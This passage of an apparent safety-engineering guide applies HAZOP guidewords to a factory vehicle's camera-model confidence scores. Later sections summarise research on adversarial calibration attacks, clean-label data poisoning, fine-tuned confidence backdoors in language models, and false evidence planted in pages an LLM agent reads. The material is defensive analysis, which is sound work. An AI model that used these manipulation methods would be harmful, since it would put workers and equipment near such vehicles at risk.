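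Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, kept most of the classical words but gave them new meanings for perception. "No" came to mean a missed object, "as well as" an object that isn't there, and "other than" a wrong class. They dropped "before" and "after" because they were interested in the system's finished picture of the scene, not the order in which its elements appeared. They added "intermittent" for an object the system identifies, loses and identifies again. One of their examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona. The software reclassified her repeatedly and discarded her earlier movements each time, so at one point it predicted she would move along the road, not across it.

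None of these words was meant for confidence scores. Chambers proposed "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" for AI systems. In the worksheet row described earlier, "overconfidence" is the same deviation as "more" applied to confidence. "More" has the advantage of being paired with "less", which leads a team to consider underconfidence as well. Chambers's published excerpt has no row for underconfidence. "Drift" is a more useful addition, since none of the eleven words prompts a team to consider slow change. Chambers applied it to "algorithm state", where the vehicle's performance degrades until it moves erratically, rather than to confidence.

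Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, looked for causes further back. Their analysis of an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock covered three levels: the whole system, the model's development and the model's internal layers. For the two lower levels, they added the guidewords "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). For development, they also redefined "part of" as an incomplete definition or setting, and "less" and "more" as amounts of data.

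These words are most useful for finding the causes of a bad score. The factory's camera model could give scores that are too high at night if staff recalibrated it on too few frames ("less") or without defining the night shift as one of its conditions ("part of"). Qi and colleagues suggest stopping at a higher level if the team has already found and mitigated all the hazards there, which means few teams should need to examine individual layers.

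### Choosing the node and the direction

A node is the part of a design that the team examines at one time. Molloy and McDermid place their node between the part of a vehicle that interprets the scene and the part that decides what to do, because the deciding part has no other information about the scene to check the interpretation against. In the factory vehicle, the corresponding node is the message from the camera model to the planner, the part of the control software that sets the speed.

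The design intent starts with the form's two requirements, which cover errors above the threshold and blocked frames reported as clear. But the planner also relies on the message containing a number between 0 and 1 that refers to "path clear", comes from the installed model and describes the latest frame. The team should write these attributes down too, because a guideword can mean different things for different attributes. In Guiochet's tables, "more" can mean that a robot sends a message too often or that a value in the message is too high.

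The team also has to state which class the score refers to. Too high a score for "path clear" is dangerous, but if the model reports the probability of an obstacle, the danger is a score that is too low. It's easy to get the effect of an error backwards. In one of Molloy and McDermid's tables, a vehicle that overestimates the distance to the one ahead gets too close to it. Another table lists early emergency braking as the effect of the same error, but the braking would actually be late.

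The team records its answers to the usual HAZOP questions in a worksheet. The standard describes two sequences, which cover the same combinations. The team can apply every guideword to one attribute before moving to the next attribute, or apply one guideword to every attribute before moving to the next guideword.

### A worksheet for the factory vehicle

In this worksheet, the text in italics comes from Chambers's row on overconfidence. The rest is an illustration that applies the published words to the invented camera model. The safeguard column omits the laser scanners and emergency stop buttons because they may help in every row.

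| Guideword and its source | Deviation | Possible causes | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (IEC) | No usable score for a frame | Crashed model; lost message; numerical overflow | The vehicle stops, or keeps going if the planner reuses the last score | None | Treat a missing or invalid score as 0 |
| More (IEC); "overconfidence" (Chambers) | Scores for "path clear" are too high, so too many outputs at or above 0.95 are wrong | *Inadequate validation of the scores; no measure of uncertainty*; untested floor or lighting | *Collision with people or equipment; damaged goods* | *Human supervision; limits on where the vehicle may go* | Count errors in each condition; raise the threshold or narrow the operating domain |
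| Less (IEC) | Many right "path clear" outputs score below 0.95 | Dusty lens; a correction that lowers all scores | Needless stops; staff override them or lower the threshold | None | Limit needless stops; log overrides; repeat the error count before changing the threshold |
| Part of (IEC) | The score is valid for some classes of obstacle only, such as pallets but not people | Few people in the test frames | The vehicle drives towards people on high scores | None | Test and limit errors separately for people and each type of load |
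| Reverse (IEC) | Wrong outputs tend to score higher than right ones | Unfamiliar loads; planner reads the "blocked" probability as "clear" | The threshold lets the errors through | None | Check the ordering in each condition; test with a blocked path after every change |
| Other than (IEC) | The score comes from another model version or uses another scale | An update without new settings; percentages instead of fractions | The threshold no longer has its tested meaning | Planner rejects values outside 0 to 1 | Send the version and scale with each score; stop if they don't match |
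| Late (IEC) | The score describes an old frame | Overloaded processor; frozen camera | The vehicle acts on an outdated "clear" | None | Record the time at the camera; treat old scores as missing |
| Intermittent (Molloy and McDermid) | The score keeps crossing 0.95 | Flickering lamps; reflections | Jerky driving; short bursts towards an obstacle | None | Require several high scores in a row before restarting |
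| Drift (Chambers) | The error rate at a given score rises over weeks | Lens wear; fuller aisles; new goods | The error rate exceeds its limit while each score looks normal | The form expires after six months | Label a sample of recent frames every month |

Some of these rows depend on small programming choices. If a calculation overflows, the softmax can return "not a number", a special value that makes any "less than" or "greater than" comparison false. A planner programmed to "stop if the score is below 0.95" would then keep going, while one programmed to "drive only if the score is at least 0.95" would stop, although the two instructions look equivalent.

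For the guideword "more", Chambers recommends using explainable AI for confidence scores and including uncertainty estimates in path planning. An explanation might help a developer see why a score is too high, but it doesn't give the error rate, so the worksheet requires a count instead.

The "part of" row shows why an overall limit can be too weak. Suppose staff test 1,000 encounters with obstacles, 950 with pallets and 50 with people, and the model reports "clear" with a high score for five of the pallets and five of the people. It misses 1% of obstacles overall but 10% of people.

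A reversed value is sometimes physically impossible. For example, a forward-facing sensor cannot measure a distance to something behind the vehicle. Molloy and McDermid recommend detecting and rejecting such values, and mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it didn't respond to them. That check would not catch a reversed confidence score. If the planner uses the probability of "blocked" as the probability of "clear", it reads 0.97 instead of 0.03, and both are valid values. Putting a box in front of the vehicle would reveal this fault immediately.

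A reversal in the model itself is harder to find. Suppose 900 right outputs score 0.96 and 100 wrong ones score 0.99. At a threshold of 0.95, 10% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If someone raises the threshold to 0.98 to be safer, the system accepts only the 100 wrong outputs.

For "other than", a range check catches only the most obvious faults. If the planner expects scores from 0 to 1 but receives percentages, the check rejects 97 but accepts 0.97, which means a probability of less than 1%. The check can also miss a change of scale within the expected range. For a rescaled score like Jev's, a threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If an update replaces that score with plain probabilities, the planner starts accepting outputs with a probability of only 0.90, and no value is out of range. Faults like this may be common. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography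 Support* (2026) describes a similar guideword analysis, in which wrong values frequently arose from configuration, calibration or threshold errors.

Whether a score is too late depends on the vehicle's speed. At 1.5 metres a second, the vehicle has moved 1.2 metres by the time a score is 0.8 seconds old. The score's timestamp has to record when the camera took the picture. If the camera freezes, the model may keep producing new scores from the same old image, and a timestamp from the model would make them look current.

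*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) illustrates intermittency with a system that shows a green light above 50% and a red one otherwise, so tiny fluctuations can make it switch back and forth. For the factory vehicle, suppose a pallet blocks the path for three seconds, and each of the 30 frames has a 2% chance of a wrong "clear" score of at least 0.95. If errors in different frames were independent and one high score were enough to restart the vehicle, it would move towards the pallet in 45% of such encounters. Requiring three high scores in a row would reduce that to about 0.02%. Since frames from one encounter are not independent, the real improvement would be much smaller, and staff should measure it over whole encounters.

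The worksheet leaves out "as well as", "early", "before" and "after". The team should still record that it considered them, as the mammography study did for words that didn't apply. "As well as" could describe two model versions sending scores at once during an update, which the version check covers. Frames can also arrive out of order, so that an old score replaces a newer one. Checking each frame's time prevents this.

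### When a low score is the hazard

Underconfidence can be hazardous even though it makes the vehicle stop, because a sudden stop can itself be dangerous. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. A driver may run into the car ahead if that car slows down for a light that doesn't exist. The factory vehicle could also stop just in front of another vehicle or block an emergency exit.

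Repeated stops also change how people behave. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating advice from language models in industry, warns that people may ignore correct advice given with too little confidence, and that highly confident wrong advice can make them too trusting.

One of Guiochet's projects was a robot that helps patients to stand up and walk. The analyst considered a case in which the robot wrongly detected a low battery and refused to start. The patient would be confused, and the analyst rated the severity as "none". But the project's hazard list also includes "frequent false positive alarms", which the HAZOP identified and an earlier preliminary hazard analysis had missed. A single needless refusal may be harmless even though a long series of false alarms is not, so the team should assess both.

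Suppose the factory vehicle stops 200 times a shift and only two of the stops are for real obstacles. A remote operator who presses "resume" every time is right 99% of the time, and will be tempted to stop looking at the picture. If the operator restarts the vehicle without looking in 20% of cases and the model misses 1% of obstacles, the vehicle will drive on in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 20.8% of encounters with obstacles, unless another safeguard stops it. Eliminating the model's misses would lower this only to 20%, so reducing the needless stops would be much more useful.

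The "more" row lists operators' supervision as an existing safeguard against overconfidence in unusual conditions, but underconfidence in ordinary conditions can weaken that safeguard. A team that analyzes each row separately will miss this connection unless it looks for it.

### Accurate outputs can also be hazardous

A guideword looks for a departure from the design intent, but the intent itself may be inadequate. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, provide a check on this. They classify hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers expected such behaviour from their tests. They call the four combinations "hazard contribution modes", and give a driving or flying example of each:

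| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Possible equivalent in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping system correctly locates lane markings, but roadworks have made them obsolete | "Path clear" is right and its score is justified, but a person is about to step into the marked path |
| Expected with error | Known sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is | The model is wrong on wet floors as often as it was in the tests |
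| Unexpected and accurate | A drone's best learned manoeuvre is to turn left, where the rules of the air require a right turn | The model correctly reports a clear path on a new route that is closed to vehicles |
| Unexpected with error | A system fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background | The model gives "path clear" a high score when a pallet in black film blocks the path |

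Most of the worksheet's deviations in the score itself are errors, whether expected or unexpected. In the examples where the score is accurate, it meets its design intent, so no guideword applied to the score would reveal the hazard. The team has to change the intent, for instance by having the model look for people near the path as well as in it. Faults in the message, such as a late score, don't fit the scheme well, because the score may have been accurate when the model produced it.

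The distinction between expected and unexpected modes is more useful for choosing the action. Smith and colleagues think that prevention during development can largely deal with expected modes, while handling unexpected ones depends more on detection and recovery in operation. They suggest dataset shift and insufficient validation as two causes of unexpected behaviour, and caution that their list of modes is not meant to be complete.

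Dataset shift belongs in the cause column. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) compares it to the physical processes that make parts fail, as a general cause of failures rather than a specific failure. The same change in lighting could make the confidence score too high, too low or intermittent, and each needs a different action.

### How reliable is the worksheet?

Another team might produce a different worksheet. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, notes that there is little guidance on adapting guidewords to autonomous driving, and Qi and colleagues concede that choosing them is "quite subjective". *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses yet another new set: "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". Guiochet argues that it doesn't matter which word leads a team to a hazard, as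 long as the team finds it. One person might find a frozen score through "late" and another through "locked function", a term from a lane-centring study that Hawkins describes.

The analyst's judgement has a larger effect. Guiochet reports how many deviations the analysts considered in three robot projects, and how many they found meaningful. Adding up the counts for use cases and messages gives these totals:

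| Project | Considered | Meaningful | With a recommendation | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS, factory robot with an arm | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 394 | 21 |
| MIRAS, walking aid | 993 | 297 (30%) | 157 | 16 |
| SAPHARI, factory robot that carries parts | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 86 | 28 |

Guiochet describes the projects as nearly equal in complexity, but each had a different analyst. The share of meaningful deviations ranged from 6% to 45%, and part of that variation may therefore come from the analysts rather than the robots. The project with the lowest share produced the longest list of hazards, so the number of completed rows is a poor measure of quality.

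Two teams working separately would give a better indication of how many deviations have been missed. Suppose one finds 18 credible deviations, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, for a total of 21 different deviations. If the teams were independent and every deviation were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 18 × 15 / 12 = 22.5, which suggests that one or two are missing. But some deviations are harder to find than others, and both teams tend to miss the same ones, so the true number is probably higher.

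The number of combinations can also become unmanageable. Hawkins cites the lane-centring study, which applied seven guidewords to 24 functions and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. For the factory vehicle, applying nine guidewords to five uses of a score under the 12 combinations of conditions from the shift test would give 540 rows. Guiochet's analysts took less than half a person-month for each project, so analysing 540 rows might be feasible, but most of them would repeat one another.

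Molloy and McDermid recommend noting when a guideword leads to nothing new and moving on. The team can also leave most of the 12 conditions to the shift test, which already measures the error rate in each. The team should still ask whether the lighting or the floor changes a row's consequence. Guiochet's tables don't record such conditions, which he lists as a limitation, but Molloy and McDermid's worksheet has a column for the situation.

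The hardest problem is that many of these deviations cannot be detected from a single output. In a chemical plant, a gauge can show that the pressure in a pipe is too high, but a "path clear" score of 0.97 looks the same whether such outputs are wrong 3% or 30% of the time. One wrong output with that score proves little, because a calibrated model would also be wrong in about 3% of such cases.

| What it takes to notice the deviation | Guidewords |
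|---|---|
| One message | No; late, if the message includes the time of the frame; other than, if it includes the version and scale |
| A few seconds of messages | Intermittent |
| Many outputs with known right answers | More, less, part of, reverse, drift |

For the last group, an action such as "the planner checks the score" would be worthless. The team has to specify who will label which frames and how often, and how many errors should trigger an investigation.

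For example, staff could label 100 independent "path clear" outputs with scores of at least 0.95 every month and investigate if four or more are wrong. If the true error rate is still 1%, the check would raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 5%, the check would have a 74% chance of detecting the change each month, so the vehicle could easily run for a month or two with the higher error rate before anyone noticed.

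## Deliberate manipulation of confidence

The team's worksheet lists only accidental causes, but someone who wants the vehicle to hit something, or to stand still all day, could also change the score on purpose without changing any of the model's answers. Labelling a sample of frames every month can reveal a worn lens, but it would probably miss one minute of tampering with the camera images.

### Moving the score but not the answer

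Suppose a pallet blocks the path and the camera model wrongly reports "path clear", with logits of 2.0 for "clear" and 1.0 for "blocked". The confidence score is 0.73, so the vehicle stops. If an attacker alters the image slightly and the gap between the logits grows from 1 to 3, the score rises to 0.953 and the vehicle drives on. The model reports "path clear" in both cases, so its measured accuracy does not change. A slight alteration can have this effect because the logits depend on thousands of pixel values, and many tiny changes to those values can add up to a large change in the logits.

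*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that alters images to lower a classifier's confidence scores for right answers and raise them for wrong ones. The attack left an ImageNet classifier's accuracy unchanged at 77.7%, but almost all of the 20% of outputs with the highest scores were wrong. The attacker had full access to the network and changed no pixel value by more than 0.5% of its range.

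Another attack had no access to the classifier's internals and used ten other networks as a stand-in. With changes of up to 5%, the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from 6.9% to 30.1%. For an ensemble of five networks, it rose from 6.4% to 29.1%, or to 38.1% if the stand-in networks had the same design as the ensemble's. A network with an extra output trained to reject doubtful images did no better, as its error rate on accepted images rose from 0.67% to 8.29%.

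This attack requires the attacker to know which answers are wrong, or to have another model that can identify them. But an attacker who wants the factory vehicle to keep driving can raise every "path clear" score without knowing which answers are right. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes such one-directional attacks.

An attacker who doesn't change the model's answers can exploit only the mistakes it already makes. An attacker who doesn't care about accuracy checks could also change "blocked" to "clear", so these results may understate the danger. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that changing an answer takes a larger alteration, and that the new answer may have a low score. If it does, the stopping rule would catch it.

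### Four aims and a worst case

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, study four attacks that keep the model's answers the same:

| Attack | Aim | Effect on the factory vehicle | Closest guideword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Lower all scores | Needless stops | Less |
| Overconfidence | Raise all scores | Drives on when "path clear" is wrong | More |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lower the scores of right answers and raise those of wrong ones | Stops on clear paths and drives towards obstacles | Reverse |
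| Random confidence | Give each output a random score | Stops and starts for no reason | Other than |

They also derive the highest ECE that such an attack can cause. Let q be the model's accuracy, which the attack doesn't change, and K the number of classes. A wrong answer contributes most when its score is 1, which makes the gap between score and correctness 1. A right answer contributes most when its score is as low as possible. The top score is the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so it can't be below 1/K, and the gap is at most 1 − 1/K. Therefore

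ECE ≤ (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

Binning cannot raise the ECE above this limit, because gaps within a bin can cancel each other but cannot increase the total. With an accuracy of 0.9 and ten classes, the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

Of that 0.91 limit on ECE, 0.81 comes from right answers with low scores and only 0.10 from wrong answers with high scores. For a two-class camera model with 97% accuracy, the limit is 0.515, of which wrong answers account for 0.03. A high ECE under attack therefore mostly measures needless stops. But at this limit every right answer scores about 0.5 and every wrong answer scores 1, so all outputs above the action threshold are wrong.

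### Results on photographs and traffic signs

Obadinma and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 images each from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs in 101 classes) and a German traffic-sign benchmark with 43 classes. The attacker could query the model but not look inside it, and could change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range. The table gives the ECE of a 50-layer network.

| | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
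|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 88.1% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| No attack | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.361 | 0.396 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.344 | 0.399 |

The worst results were well below the theoretical limits of 0.98 to 0.99, partly because the researchers capped the attack at 1,000 steps. A vision transformer was about as vulnerable, and larger models were not consistently safer.

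The overconfidence attack is the most dangerous one for a stopping rule, although its row looks the least alarming. It improved the ECE on Caltech-101 and raised the average score on CIFAR-100 to 0.996. At that average, fewer than one in ten scores can have been below 0.95, although 12% of the answers were wrong. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car that fails to brake for a stop sign because the model is confident in a wrong answer.

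Lowering a score was easier than raising it. For traffic signs with scores near 0.90, lowering the score by about ten points took 12 queries on average, while raising it by that much took 99. An attacker may therefore find it easier to cause needless stops, which can lead operators to restart the vehicle without looking.

Detectors built for ordinary attacks, which change the answer, were less reliable against overconfidence attacks. One detector had an AUROC of 0.99 for an ordinary attack on traffic signs but 0.50, no better than chance, for the overconfidence version. The same detector again had an AUROC of 0.99 when the attacker had full access to the network and used a different method. A supplier's detection figure therefore applies only to the attacks in the supplier's test.

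### Recalibration and adversarial training

The next table gives the ECE of the same kind of network under the maximum miscalibration attack. Without an attack, the ECE was at most 0.061 in every case.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Recalibration with a smooth curve (splines) | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
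| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| AAA | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling hardly helped, because it treats an attacked output like any other output with the same logits. AAA adjusts the outputs to stop attackers who search for an attack by querying the model's scores, so its results don't show that it protects against someone who has a copy of the network.

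Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues propose, has the lowest ECE in two of the three columns, but it would be a poor choice for the factory. It moves low scores into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that attacks do most harm by lowering the scores of right answers. Those attacks do increase the ECE most, but raising low scores could also bring more wrong "path clear" outputs up to the unchanged threshold of 0.95, and the vehicle would then drive on.

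Adversarial training includes attacked images in the training data. On CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy from 88% to 79%. Evidence on how well it protects confidence scores is mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard adversarial training gave little protection against their attack. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger benefit for a 50-layer ImageNet network. With pixel changes of at most 0.8%, the most harmful attack in the paper raised the ECE of an ordinary network from 3.7% to 47.2%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 9.0% to 13.5%. Without an attack, the adversarially trained network was therefore less well calibrated than the ordinary one. This difference was larger on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the ECE without an attack from 3.1% to 20.7%.

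One attack by Emde and colleagues raised all the confidence scores of an adversarially trained ImageNet network, and the network's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 9.0% to 0.9%. An engineer who monitored only the ECE would have seen an improvement. Emde and colleagues also describe how an attacker could do the opposite and make the calibration look bad so that the operator takes the model out of service.

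### What a certificate covers

A defence that withstands known attacks may fail against new ones. Certification tries to prove a limit that holds for every change up to a given size, the radius R. For each image, Emde and colleagues start from guarantees that no change within R alters the answer and that the score stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They get these guarantees by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging the network's outputs.

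The worst-case Brier score then follows directly. An attacker does most damage by moving right answers to l and wrong ones to u, so

worst-case Brier score = average of (1 − l)² for right answers and u² for wrong answers

Suppose 95 of 100 outputs are right, all have a score of 0.9, and an attack can move each score only within the range 0.8 to 1.0. The Brier score is 0.05 without an attack. An attack raises it the most by lowering the scores of the right outputs to 0.8 and raising those of the wrong outputs to 1.0, so the Brier score under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.088.

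The worst-case ECE is harder to find, because a small change can move a score into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it with a numerical solver and call the result an approximate certified calibration error. The solver may miss the true maximum, so this figure can be too low and, unlike the limit for the Brier score, is not proven.

On CIFAR-10, they compared adversarially trained models with versions that they trained further on attacks against calibration:

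| Radius | Answers certified as correct | Approximate worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Best result with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The further training helped at the larger radii, but on ImageNet the improvement was only 1–2%.

These radii are small. Each one limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, so a radius of 1.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 1.8% of its range. A sticker that covers 5 × 5 pixels and changes each value there by half its range has a size of 4.3, far outside the certified radius. The method also requires a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, and the guarantees apply to the averaged model, so the vehicle would have to run that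 model. At ten frames a second, the same number of copies would require a million network evaluations per second. Using fewer copies would reduce the computation but leave more answers uncertified.

For the factory, guarantees for single images are more useful than a certified ECE, because the analyst can use them to count the encounters in which an attack might succeed. Suppose staff test 300 independent encounters with obstacles, using one frame from each. In six, the model wrongly reports "path clear" and u is at least 0.95. In nine others, the model's answer is not guaranteed. An attacker within the radius might make the vehicle drive on in all 15 encounters, which is 5% of the total, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 7.6%. This bound covers the form's second requirement, but only for attacks within the radius and encounters like those in the test.

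"Certified" can also describe a guarantee about calibration error estimated from a finite sample. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives such a guarantee, and needs about ten million outputs to determine the error to within about 0.02. The guarantee covers chance error in sampling but doesn't protect against someone who alters the inputs afterwards.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add to the training data can manipulate a model's confidence without tampering with the camera. *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that created false confidence around one chosen input of a kind the model was not trained to recognise. Without the attack, the model would have rejected that input because of its low score. The attack did not reduce overall performance,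 and the altered training examples kept their correct labels, so a person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong.

In the factory, the chosen input might be a pallet wrapped in black film. The test set has no such pallets, so the test would show no more errors than before. Language models have a similar weakness. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes how an attacker can use fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in a model's confidence. The backdoor has no effect until a particular trigger appears in the input.

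One defence limits the influence of any single training or calibration example. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, train separate classifiers on separate parts of the data and combine their scores. They also calibrate several prediction sets on different subsets of the calibration data and combine those. The resulting guarantee covers tampering with stored data, but not altered camera images.

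### Language models and false evidence

Attacks on a language model's confidence score often change its answer too. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered questions and prompts to lower the models' stated confidence while roughly preserving the meaning. Average confidence fell by up to 30%. In their tests of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, changes such as swapping, deleting or replacing random words lowered confidence by only 7.6 points on average, but altered 42% of previously correct answers. They report that most defences were ineffective or made matters worse. These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

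False evidence can produce wrong answers with high scores. This is more worrying than a lowered score, which would only make the factory's route planner ask the supervisor. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models similar to Jev that choose an action after reading a page. When the page contained poisoned evidence, the models were right 36.6% of the time, with an average confidence of 76.0%. Some low scores remained close to the actual accuracy, but high scores did not, and raising the threshold did not reliably remove the errors. In the factory, anyone who can write in the shift log could try this by adding a false entry about a closed aisle. Restricting who can write in the log would therefore help more than a stricter threshold.

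### Attackers in the hazard record

An error rate from ordinary frames is an average over the situations the vehicle usually meets, but an attacker chooses the situation. The 1% limit from 300 error-free encounters applies only to encounters like those in the test. An attacker who finds one altered image that works can use it in every encounter, and the vehicle will drive on each time. Importance weighting cannot correct for this because the test set contains no altered images to weight.

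Several safeguards against random errors are also weaker against a deliberate attack. Requiring three high scores in a row helps little if the attacker alters every frame. A second camera with a similar model may fail along with the first, because attacks can transfer between networks. The safety laser scanners don't use the camera's images, so they still help unless the attacker can tamper with them too.

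The team could record the attack as another cause of an existing deviation, for example under "more". That row already lists the consequence and the safeguards, so the team can see at once whether anything else would stop the vehicle. But the row's action is to count errors in each condition, which doesn't address an attacker. Someone might also apply the measured error rate to the whole row, including the attack. And a maximum miscalibration attack would appear under "more", "less" and "reverse", perhaps with different assumptions in each.

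A separate threat record avoids these problems because it states what the attacker can do:

| Field | Example for the factory vehicle |
|---|---|
| Access | Can alter images between the camera and the model, and can see the scores; has no copy of the model |
| Size of change | Up to 5% of each pixel value's range |
| Aims | Make the vehicle drive on, or make it stop needlessly |
| Deviations affected | More, less, reverse |
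| Assumed effect | The stopping rule fails whenever the attacker wants it to |
| Controls | Authenticate the images; hide the scores from other systems; keep the laser scanners separate |
| Review | After any change in access, or a new published attack |

Its weakness is that it may reach only the security staff, who may not know that a false "path clear" can injure someone. The safety team may then keep counting the stopping rule as a safeguard.

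It is best to keep one record for each threat and cite it in the cause column of every affected row. Attackers with different access need separate records. Someone who supplies training images can cause false confidence without seeing the vehicle, and someone who places objects in front of the camera is not limited to small pixel changes. The digital image attacks described here don't show how well a physical attack would work in this factory, so the site would have to test that.

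Testing by friendly attackers helps find weaknesses, but 300 failed attempts don't prove a success rate below 1%, because the next attacker may use a better method. Test frames also can't be used to measure how often anyone will try, which is a judgement about motive and access. The analyst should therefore leave attacks out of the measured error rate, assume that the stopping rule fails against anyone with the stated access, and check whether the remaining safeguards are enough.

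## Deriving a residual hazard rate

Even if nobody attacks the vehicle, the site manager will want to know how often it can be expected to drive towards someone. A short argument seems to provide the answer:

1. The camera model's score is calibrated.
2. The vehicle keeps its speed only if "path clear" scores 0.95 or above.
3. So at most 5% of the outputs it acts on are wrong.
4. So the hazard rate follows from that 5%.

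The calibration premise has to hold for high-scoring "path clear" outputs in the conditions the vehicle will meet. A test can support it only within a margin of error and for conditions similar to those tested. In the earlier rainy-month example, a score that was right on average in dry weather understated the error rate by eight percentage points.

The premise about the threshold depends on how software and people behave. It is false if the planner reuses an old score, applies the wrong scale or lets an operator restart the vehicle without looking.

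If both premises are true, the 5% limit follows. The error rate above the threshold is then 1 minus the average accepted score, so an average of 0.99 would mean that 1% of accepted outputs are wrong.

The last step fails because the percentage has the wrong denominator. Suppose the model classifies 36,000 frames an hour, the vehicle acts on the 28,800 above the confidence threshold, and 1% of those, or 288, are wrong. With that same 1% error rate, the vehicle drives on in 16% of the blocked frames if the path is blocked in 1,800 frames, and in 80% of them if it is blocked in only 360.

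A hazard rate depends on different quantities:

hazards per hour = encounters per hour × P(vehicle drives on | encounter) × P(other safeguards fail | vehicle drives on)

Each encounter with an obstacle counts once, as in the tests, no matter how many frames it lasts. The form's second requirement limits the middle factor. The last factor needs separate evidence, because whatever misleads the camera may also affect the other safeguards.

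### Failure rates for software

Some safety engineers will object to giving software any failure probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid such figures and rely on a rigorous development process instead. A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same answer for the same image, so its errors are not random in the way a worn relay's are.

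Chance enters through the images. If P(x) is the probability that the next image is x, then

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over all images x that the model gets wrong

Dong and colleagues define their reliability measure in the same way, and take P(x) from an operational profile, a description of how people will use the system. The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and the factory, and can change overnight even if nobody changes the model.

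### The stop-sign equation

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) derive a fuller equation in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* and apply it to an invented example, in which a model detects stop signs on public streets in Germany. A missed sign is a safety-related failure, and it becomes a safety violation if nothing warns the rest of the vehicle. The target is a violation probability of at most 0.002, supported with 99.99% confidence.

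In the simplest case, the vehicle never leaves its operating domain and has no monitor, so the violation probability equals the model's failure rate, p. To keep the binomial upper bound on p within 0.2%, the model must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 representative stop-sign images in testing, an observed rate below 0.15%.

In practice, a vehicle may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Let o be the share of use that is out of scope. No test can represent everything outside the operating domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails there:

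P(violation) ≤ p(1 − o) + o

Setting o at 0.0005 lowers the allowed failure rate to (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. The estimate of o would come from fleet data and expert judgement.

A monitor that flags doubtful outputs allows a higher rate. If it catches a share d of the failures within the operating domain, then

P(violation) ≤ p(1 − o − d) + o

In the example, the monitor catches 85 of 200 failures, or 42.5%. The lower bound at 99.99% confidence is about 30%, so the calculation uses d = 0.30, and the allowed failure rate rises to 0.0021.

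The vehicle can also check its location. Suppose that half of the out-of-scope use takes place abroad and that the location check detects 99% of that half. It then catches a share c = 0.495 of all out-of-scope use:

P(violation) ≤ p(1 − o − d) + o(1 − c)

This raises the allowed failure rate to 0.0025. Kläs and colleagues recommend also using general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but doubt that any benefit from them should be counted in a calculation. Measuring their detection rate would require a representative sample of everything outside the operating domain, which nobody has.

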